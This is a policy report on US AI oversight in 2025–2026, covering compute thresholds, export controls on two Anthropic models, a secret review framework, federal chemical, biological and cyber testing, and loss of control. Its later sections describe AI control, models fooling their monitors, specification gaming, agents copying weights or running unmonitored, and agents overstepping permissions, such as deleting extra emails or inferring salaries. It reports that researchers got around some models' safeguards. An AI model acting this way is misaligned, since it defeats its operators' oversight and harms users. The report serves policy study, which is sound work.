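Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. The first designs proteins, has no hacking ability, and took 2 × 10²³ operations to train on genetic data. Its developer would have had to report it in 2023, but it cannot become a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The center's separate tests for biological risks might still identify that danger. The second model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and is extremely good at breaking into computers. The interim reporting rule would not have applied to it, but Trump's category is meant to cover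 models of this kind.

Testing a model's abilities has an advantage over counting the operations used to train it, because the government is worried about what the model can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this argument and says that a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order.

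Counting training operations has some advantages over using benchmarks. A developer can estimate the count before training starts and report its plans, while a benchmark requires a model to test. The count also covers dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Developers can calculate it themselves, whereas under Trump's order they have to ask the government whether a model meets a threshold that they may not be allowed to see.

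### Testing the old threshold on the models of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification on social media that backslashN reported on the forum LessWrong (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

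If Biden's interim threshold had still applied, Anthropic would not have had to report most of these models, even though they were the kind of general-purpose systems, near the limit of what AI could do, that it was supposed to identify. By 2026, the threshold had clearly stopped working as a way to find the most capable models.

It is unclear whether the old rule would have missed the most dangerous models. Kaplan's statement is only about "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the rule would have covered the two models that alarmed the government in June.

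Biden's defenders can also point out that he meant the threshold to be temporary. Developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models every year. If the operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the Commerce Department would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models of the same ability. Regular updates like this would have kept the rule from becoming useless, but the lower threshold would also cover many older or less efficient models that pose no special danger.

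The states now have this problem. Under California's law, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and its developer does not have to publish a report before releasing it. California's legislators foresaw some of this, and the law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definition every year from 2027.

Kaplan was writing mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a better indicator of a model's ability than a count of operations, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. However, it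 does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use them for tasks such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

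Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the government's order unprecedented. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models.

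The department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it tell a particular company that it needs a license because its product might reach foreign military intelligence services. It did not use Order 14409 for any of this.

Both grounds are open to doubt. The regulation on military intelligence applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of the regulation unprecedented, but thought the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern.

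A more basic question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department might reply that giving access may amount to giving away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak. Engineers can likewise, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United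 States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. Without a ruling, the department can make the same claim about another model.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for covered frontier models. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, but the administration has kept it private.

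CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that people outside the process did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

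There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose or to pass them without being any safer, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows how to exploit. These reasons do not apply to the rules of the review, such as how long it takes or whether a company can challenge the result.

A letter to Trump from 28 organizations made a similar distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed it on 9 September along with groups that rarely agree, including the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that it might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They argued that a framework known only to the largest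 AI companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules.

The secrecy is also a change from 2023, when anyone could read Biden's thresholds, work out whether a model crossed them and argue that they were wrong, as critics of the 10²⁶ threshold did.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Some analysts argue that the government has been licensing AI models since June 2026, although Order 14409 has none of the usual features of a licensing system: a law that forbids an activity without permission, conditions for permission published by an agency, and a way for failed applicants to appeal.

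The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary program was really an involuntary system of preapproval, as its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order. That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

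The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In his view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so its consent was not really voluntary. He also worries about favoritism. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts when it imposed the controls. Without public rules, officials could also give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. But he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

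CNBC reported in July that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the White House approves companies' releases.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. It expected the courts to block any attempt. Conner's argument can also be right, because it concerns what companies will do to avoid a fight rather than what the government may require. A company that refuses a request breaks no law, but it may receive a letter that forces its product off the market before a court can act.

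The evidence for licensing is strong for June and July 2026, when two leading companies held back or withdrew models because the government wanted them to, but weaker since August. The unpublished framework may have made approval routine, or it may have given companies clear terms they are free to decline.

In June some people in the industry already wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). They had supported Trump partly because he promised to leave AI developers alone. Biden's order had required companies to file reports but had not given officials a way to stop a model's release.

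Some proposed remedies would formalize the government's power. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish an export control describing the technical features of the models it is worried about. Developers would then at least know in advance which models needed a license, as they did when the test was a published number.

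## Chemical, biological and cyber testing at the renamed center

The NSA decides which models cross the classified cyber threshold of June 2026. The center at NIST still does its own, broader testing, which covers chemistry, biology and hacking and depends on agreements with AI companies. When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and the White House named more risks seven weeks later.

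### Weapons and DNA in the Action Plan

In the AI Action Plan, the White House warned of national security risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Lutnick had not mentioned radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Explosives were also missing from the weapons examples in Biden's Executive Order 14110 and from NIST's 2024 list of generative AI risks.

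The longer list probably changed little in practice, since Lutnick had only offered examples and the center's interagency taskforce already covered nuclear and radiological security. The plan's wording on timing is more informative, because it supports the milder reading of "demonstrable", under which the center can look for a danger before anyone has shown that it exists. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose" new risks "in the near future", and it wanted agencies to understand these risks "as they emerge".

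The White House also argued that the government should test American models because American companies lead, so the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This reason for testing applies even if everyone trusts the company that made the model. The White House put the center in charge of these evaluations, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. It also told agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

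The biosecurity section is mainly about DNA. Companies sell laboratories genetic material made to a given sequence. Someone who used an AI model to plan a biological attack might still need to order this material, so screening orders can stop an attack even if the model's safeguards have failed. Screening means comparing each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and verifying who the customer is.

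The White House wanted every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use only suppliers that do both. Biden's order had already linked research funding to screening. The White House added a demand for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation", in which a supplier declares that it complies. It also asked its science office to help suppliers share data about suspicious customers, because a buyer turned away by one company could otherwise try another.

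This is stricter than the administration's approach to AI models, which companies submit for testing voluntarily. But a buyer without federal funding could still look for a supplier that does not screen, and comparison with known sequences is less effective at catching a new design.

### Agreements with five American developers

The center inherited the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so it now has agreements with five of the leading American developers.

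The new agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, and joint research. Companies may give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. Testers can't learn how much a model knows about a nerve agent if it refuses to discuss it. With an unprotected version, they can measure the model's abilities first and then test separately how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

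The center has also made agreements with organizations that do not build frontier models. NIST says these include OpenMined, a nonprofit, and the General Services Administration (GSA), and that the center will help the GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies.

The best-documented result of the work with American companies is in cybersecurity. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the center and its British counterpart had helped them find and fix weaknesses. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, the work with the center had uncovered two previously unknown flaws affecting its AI agents. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer an agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

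OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker because of other protections. Researchers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which the center had studied before it was renamed, and the attack worked. The center was therefore continuing its earlier work, this time helping to protect a commercial product. UK AISI, the British institute, credited the companies with giving the testers tools and details of safeguards that are not public.

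Companies have their own reasons to want this help. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that the company's partnerships with the two governments could strengthen safeguards and make evaluations more reliable.

The public has learned much less about what American models can do. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an American model that they had tested before its release. Since the renaming, all the evaluations of particular models on NIST's list of the center's announcements appear to be of Chinese models. In July 2026, for example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was well behind the most recent leading models at cyber tasks.

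The center has a practical reason for this difference. Anyone can download a Chinese model whose weights are public, but American companies share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the center published unflattering results. But if dangerous abilities appear first in American models, as the White House reasons, outsiders cannot see the most important findings.

### DualChem

The most detailed public figures on chemical risk come from DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Scale is a private company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. DualChem is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed with the office in February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute.

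Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Specialists from the center and other agencies helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to classify the questions. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules, confirming the result, and managing information.

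All the questions are "dual-use", here meaning that the same answer could help either legitimate research or someone trying to cause harm. Many older safety tests ask for something plainly dangerous and count how often the model refuses, which is easy for a well-trained model. A real attacker would be more likely to ask what a graduate student might ask, and DualChem is meant to cover such requests.

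Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average and that the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one.

These figures show that models can help with the knowledge involved, but they are weaker evidence that models help people make weapons. Purifying a substance is harder than answering a question about purification, and an attacker would also have to get equipment and ingredients and work for long enough without being noticed. The participants were also not beginners. Someone with no training in chemistry might gain more from a model because they start with less knowledge, or gain less because they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

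Scale's findings on safeguards are more worrying. Models often identified a question as dual-use but still gave a substantive answer, and across the models, identifying a risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more in the opposite case, but the models did not follow this pattern.

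Not every answer should count as a failure, since most people who ask such questions are presumably students and researchers, and a model that refused them all would be of little use in a laboratory. But the models' refusals did not track how dangerous the questions were. When Scale asked the models to rate the severity of a scenario, their ratings also agreed only weakly with those of human experts, so a developer could not fix the problem just by telling its model to refuse whatever it rates as severe.

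Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company had kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance. This makes the scores more trustworthy as a measure of ability, but harder for other laboratories to check. He also said Scale could build similar tests in any area the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in that offer, but the center has good reason to consider it because its staff is small. DualChem took 20 months from agreement to release, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

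### Measuring uplift

DualChem's comparison of people with and without a model is a simple measurement of uplift. The center is now trying to establish common practices for such studies. It published a draft on 24 November 2026, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027. An earlier draft, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covered tests that a computer can give to a model on its own.

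Uplift studies are harder to run than automated tests because they need human participants. Suppose testers recruit 100 volunteers with some training in chemistry and randomly assign them to two groups of 50. Everyone has two days to make a harmless substance that is about as hard to produce as a dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the AI model. Sixteen people (32%) succeed without the model, and 24 (48%) succeed with it. These percentages are the same as in DualChem, but here they are the shares of people who completed a laboratory task.

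uplift = 48% − 32% = 16 percentage points

The result looks large, but some of the difference may be luck, because one group may have happened to include better chemists. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 50 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percentage points

The true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 35 points, so the model might make no difference or might double the success rate. If the testers had 200 people in each group and got the same percentages, the margin would fall to about 9.5 points and the range would be roughly 6.5 to 25.5, so they could be fairly confident that the model helped. A study that finds "no significant uplift" may have had too few participants to detect a real effect.

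The testers' other choices also affect the result. If the comparison group uses a search engine that gives AI-written summaries, both groups have some help from AI and the study will understate the uplift. Testing a model with its safeguards in place measures the help an ordinary user can get, while testing it without them measures the help available to someone who has found a way around them. A study of chemists also does not measure how much the model helps novices.

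Even a well-designed study goes out of date quickly. In 2025 the research organization Active Site tested whether language models helped novices with biology in a real laboratory, and found that the models gave them little advantage. One explanation was that novices lacked "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes only from hands-on practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that another cause was the models' often wrong advice.

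They found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Novices may still lack the practical skill to succeed, but the 2025 result is now less reassuring. An agency that relies on uplift studies has to repeat them as models improve, and each repeat takes months of laboratory time and requires paid volunteers.

### Money and leadership

The center has little money for work on that scale. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the full amount would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratories. The British institute's budget is about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), published by ABC News, although the most advanced American companies are much closer to the center.

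The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, whose name was on the May announcement of the new company agreements, resigned after a few months. By early November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Frequent changes of director make it harder for companies to trust the people who handle their unreleased models, and their cooperation depends partly on that trust.

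Congress could make the center more permanent. The Commerce Department created it and could close it or change its tasks again without a vote. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office's name would then include "security" for the first time, after two renamings by the administration that left the word out.

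Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called this "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

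Even the higher figure would not have guaranteed any funding, because an authorization only caps what Congress may later provide in a separate spending bill. After the committee's vote, Obernolte's bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

### What the center stopped publishing

In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By November, the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

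In October the center, the NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives companies ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that do something unintended during training or testing. The uplift draft followed in November, and another part of NIST released its draft catalog of attacks the same month.

The timing of the halt is also unclear. NIST lists an announcement about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, between the July assessment of Kimi K3 and the October guidance. The center therefore seems to have published at least one more model evaluation after mid-August, either around the time Congress was asking about the silence or later.

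Both accounts can be largely right if the center has stopped reporting what it finds in particular models but still publishes advice on how to test and manage them. Neither the center nor the White House has given a public reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that findings create problems that general advice, such as guidance on sample sizes, does not. A finding can hurt a company's sales, help an attacker choose a model, or contradict a decision the White House has already made. The center may also have lost the staff it needs to finish evaluations, or may now send more of its results to officials in classified form.

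Some secrecy about chemical and biological tests is sensible, because a report on exactly which steps a model explained well could guide someone who wanted to misuse it. But the center can publish a general conclusion about a model's abilities while leaving out sensitive details, as it did in its Kimi K3 assessment. Without such conclusions, outsiders cannot tell whether the center follows its own published advice on evaluations, or whether a company's claims about its model agree with the government's results.

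### Closer ties to the White House

The silence has made people more concerned about who supervises the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

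Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. Senior officials made the decision in June to restrict Anthropic's models, and testers who can reach such officials directly are more useful in an emergency than testers whose reports must first go up through NIST. Without closer ties, an office with an acting director and $10 million a year may struggle to get officials' attention.

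Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would lead such work. An administration in a dispute with a developer might also release only the test results that damage the company.

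The center was never legally independent. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary renamed it and rewrote its tasks in a single announcement. The main protection for its findings was custom, including the practice of publishing them. Closer ties to the White House would be easier to defend if the center still reported its results on a regular schedule, because readers could notice when a report was missing or had changed. An informal reporting line is also harder for Congress to examine than a formal one, since there may be no document specifying who can order a change.

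Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia had proposed a different arrangement in September, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They argued that recent Supreme Court decisions had weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress could no longer count on agencies alone for neutral technical oversight. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, which would pay fees but could not choose their auditors.

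Such a system would make it harder for either a company or a president to control the result, but it would be less suited to the most severe weapons risks. Private auditors can test how a model handles ordinary software flaws, while a serious test of nuclear or chemical weapons knowledge may require classified information and government scientists. The fees would also be optional, so a company that disliked having an auditor it had not chosen could decline to take part.

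## Loss of control as a federal risk category

The center's chemical, biological and cyber tests mostly measure what a person could do with a model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developers or users and they cannot readily correct or stop it, which can happen without an attacker. Biden listed evasion of human control among the dangers of dual-use models in 2023. Lutnick did not mention it when he gave the center its tasks in June 2025, nor did the White House when it added to his examples in July. The subject returned in 2026, mainly through NIST's work on the security of AI agents.

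### The testing list of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued on 24 October 2024, contains the fullest federal instructions on testing for loss of control. Biden told the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, to build a lasting ability to test frontier models for risks relating to "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy", and others as appropriate. He assigned testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

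Biden also set a deadline. Within 180 days, or by late April 2025, the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. It would assess whether the models could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

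The last two items come closest to loss of control, although Biden did not use that phrase in the list. "Autonomously carry out malicious behavior" is ambiguous because it could describe an AI agent that plans and commits a bank theft unaided on a criminal's orders, or one that takes money nobody asked it to take. A human is in charge only in the first case. Both thefts require the ability to complete a long task without help, which testers can measure. Whether a model would steal without being told to is a separate question about its tendencies.

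The item on developing other models matters because people can normally inspect a model while they are building it. If a model could train and release a successor with hacking skills, those inspections might never happen, and switching off the first model would leave the second one running. Biden's wording also covers a person who uses one model to produce many harmful ones.

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce gave three examples of demonstrable risks. They were the first three items in Biden's instruction, in the same order, and the department left out the next item, "system autonomy", without explaining why. Officials may have thought that nobody could yet demonstrate the risk, or they may have wanted a short list. In 2024 Biden had told the center's staff to study autonomy. The words "such as" in the department's list still allowed them to test for it, but they now had to argue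 that it belonged there.

The department did mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. A test for hidden misbehavior in a Chinese model should work about as well on an American one. However, the department's wording suggests that someone hostile put the behavior there. Researchers who worry about loss of control think it could also develop unintentionally during training, in any country's models.

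Trump did not replace Biden's memorandum until June 2026, so for a year the office had two different lists on paper.

NIST's written guidance had already narrowed under Biden. In a public comment to the agency, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the April 2024 draft of the generative AI profile had mentioned misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". NIST dropped this language from the final version three months later. The institute's January 2025 draft guidance on misuse also excluded accidental harm to public safety. NIST's guidance therefore already contained little about autonomy when the Trump administration left the subject out of the center's list of tests.

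### The Action Plan's research program

In the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood". It explained that developers know in general how language models work but often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output, so the model's behavior is hard to predict. People who worry about loss of control often start from the same observation.

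The White House instead treated unpredictability as a problem because it makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, national security and other areas where lives are at stake, according to the text archived by AGORA. Better understanding would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such work.

The White House recommended a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new military technology, together with the center and the National Science Foundation. It also called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

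Interpretability is the study of a model's internal calculations to explain its outputs. For example, researchers might find activity inside a model that appears whenever it recognizes a truck, then suppress that activity and see whether the model still recognizes trucks.

Safety researchers use "AI control" to mean preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. A developer might have a second model review everything the first one does and ask a person to approve risky actions. The White House did not define "AI control systems", and it may have meant only ways of making AI follow commands.

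Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, for example by painting a pattern on a truck so that a camera system identifies it as a bus.

The same research can serve either purpose, but researchers would ask different questions:

| Subject | To make military AI reliable | To prevent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Why did the model mistake a civilian truck for a military one? | Does the model have an aim that its answers conceal? |
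| AI control | Does the system follow its operator's commands? | Can people contain the system if it tries to get around their restrictions? |
| Adversarial robustness | Can an enemy fool the system? | Can a model fool the second model that monitors it? |

The purpose also affects how researchers test. To measure reliability, they can give a system the tasks it will face in use and count its errors. The military might accept a small error rate if human analysts make more mistakes. An average error rate is less useful for loss of control, because the worry is rare situations in which a model has a reason and an opportunity to get around the people in charge. Ordinary tasks may never create such a situation, so testers have to construct one, and the model may recognize it as a test.

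A reliable system can still be dangerous. If a model has learned the wrong goal, making it more consistent will make it pursue that goal more consistently. The people running a program to expand the use of AI may also find it awkward to conclude that nobody should deploy a particular system. Those running a program on loss of control would have to be free to say so.

Biden's memorandum had placed interpretability under research on "AI safety and trustworthiness", and robustness and reliability under a separate instruction that also covered security. The White House combined these subjects and kept them as federal priorities. Researchers who worry about loss of control could gain much from the program, because a method for finding hidden aims works the same regardless of who funds it. But they would depend on DARPA to choose problems that interest them.

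### Misaligned objectives in NIST's security work

The center's early work on AI agents dealt with hijacking. In January 2026, it asked a broader question in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covered attacks and deliberate backdoors as well as uncompromised models that may still threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity".

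Its two examples were specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, and models that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". NIST said in its announcement that such models might harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

Seven months after Lutnick's statement, the center was asking about a possible cause of loss of control and calling it a security risk. That label narrows which harms count, because the traditional goals of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean keeping information secret, accurate and accessible. An agent that wrongly deletes a hospital's patient records harms availability. But if it uses a valid account to order the wrong drugs, the hospital's information may remain secret, accurate and accessible while patients suffer.

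NIST received more than 80 substantive comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats hinder adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting to agents.

NIST's work on incidents gave it another way to study failures that don't involve an attacker. At the agency's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted a passage of the Action Plan about limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail". A system can fail without being attacked, so the passage supports work on accidents as well as on security.

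NIST published the workshop's report in November as Internal Report 8621. The report covers unintended actions as well as attacks, and mainly records what participants said about current practices and gaps. NIST next plans to update its guide to cybersecurity incidents, explore new resources for model developers, and clarify who is responsible when a developer, a company deploying the model and a user are all involved.

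In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI) as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on a task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes actions that an attacker directs by hijacking an agent.

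The agencies explained that in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident.

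This definition comes close to loss of control but also includes minor incidents that people quickly stop. Some of the agencies' advice addresses more serious incidents. The agencies told developers to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, and to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". This advice is separate from the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026.

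NIST's next document was again about outside attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft by Maia Hamin of NIST and four co-authors, one of them from the British AI Security Institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition (NIST, 2025) did the same, and the new one adds a separate index of attacks on agents. The draft leaves out unintended behavior, which is reasonable for a catalog of attacks, but the omission becomes a problem if a company treats the catalog as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent.

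### The argument over security methods

Many commenters wanted NIST to build on existing security practice. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) found that the most common position was to extend NIST's current frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Not all of these commenters were writing about loss of control, but their approach is a reasonable response to it.

This approach relies on controls that work whatever causes the problem. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent without access to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, whether an attacker has hijacked it, it has misread a request or it has learned a bad goal. Isolation and an off switch also work without a theory of the model's goals. Companies already have staff and software for these controls, so they could adopt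 them faster than a new system.

Anthropic argued that NIST's frameworks for securing AI have a gap, because they assume that the harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person deliberately misusing the system. They have no category for an agent that stays within its permissions and does harm anyway. Among the company's examples are:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either.
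- An agent without access to email sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets and job offers it is allowed to read.

In each case the agent is trying to do what the user asked, and no attacker is involved. Security staff would have trouble noticing the problem, because their tools check for signs of an attack, such as stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. Anthropic observed that all seven sample incidents in NIST's incident response guide begin with "an attacker". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the term "synthetic insider threat" for an agent that, like a disloyal employee, has a bad goal and legitimate access.

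Other commenters thought that agents could do harm without having a bad goal. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) described tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times and found that agents frequently got different results under identical conditions. They gave the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, so the airline cannot count on it to enforce its refund policy.

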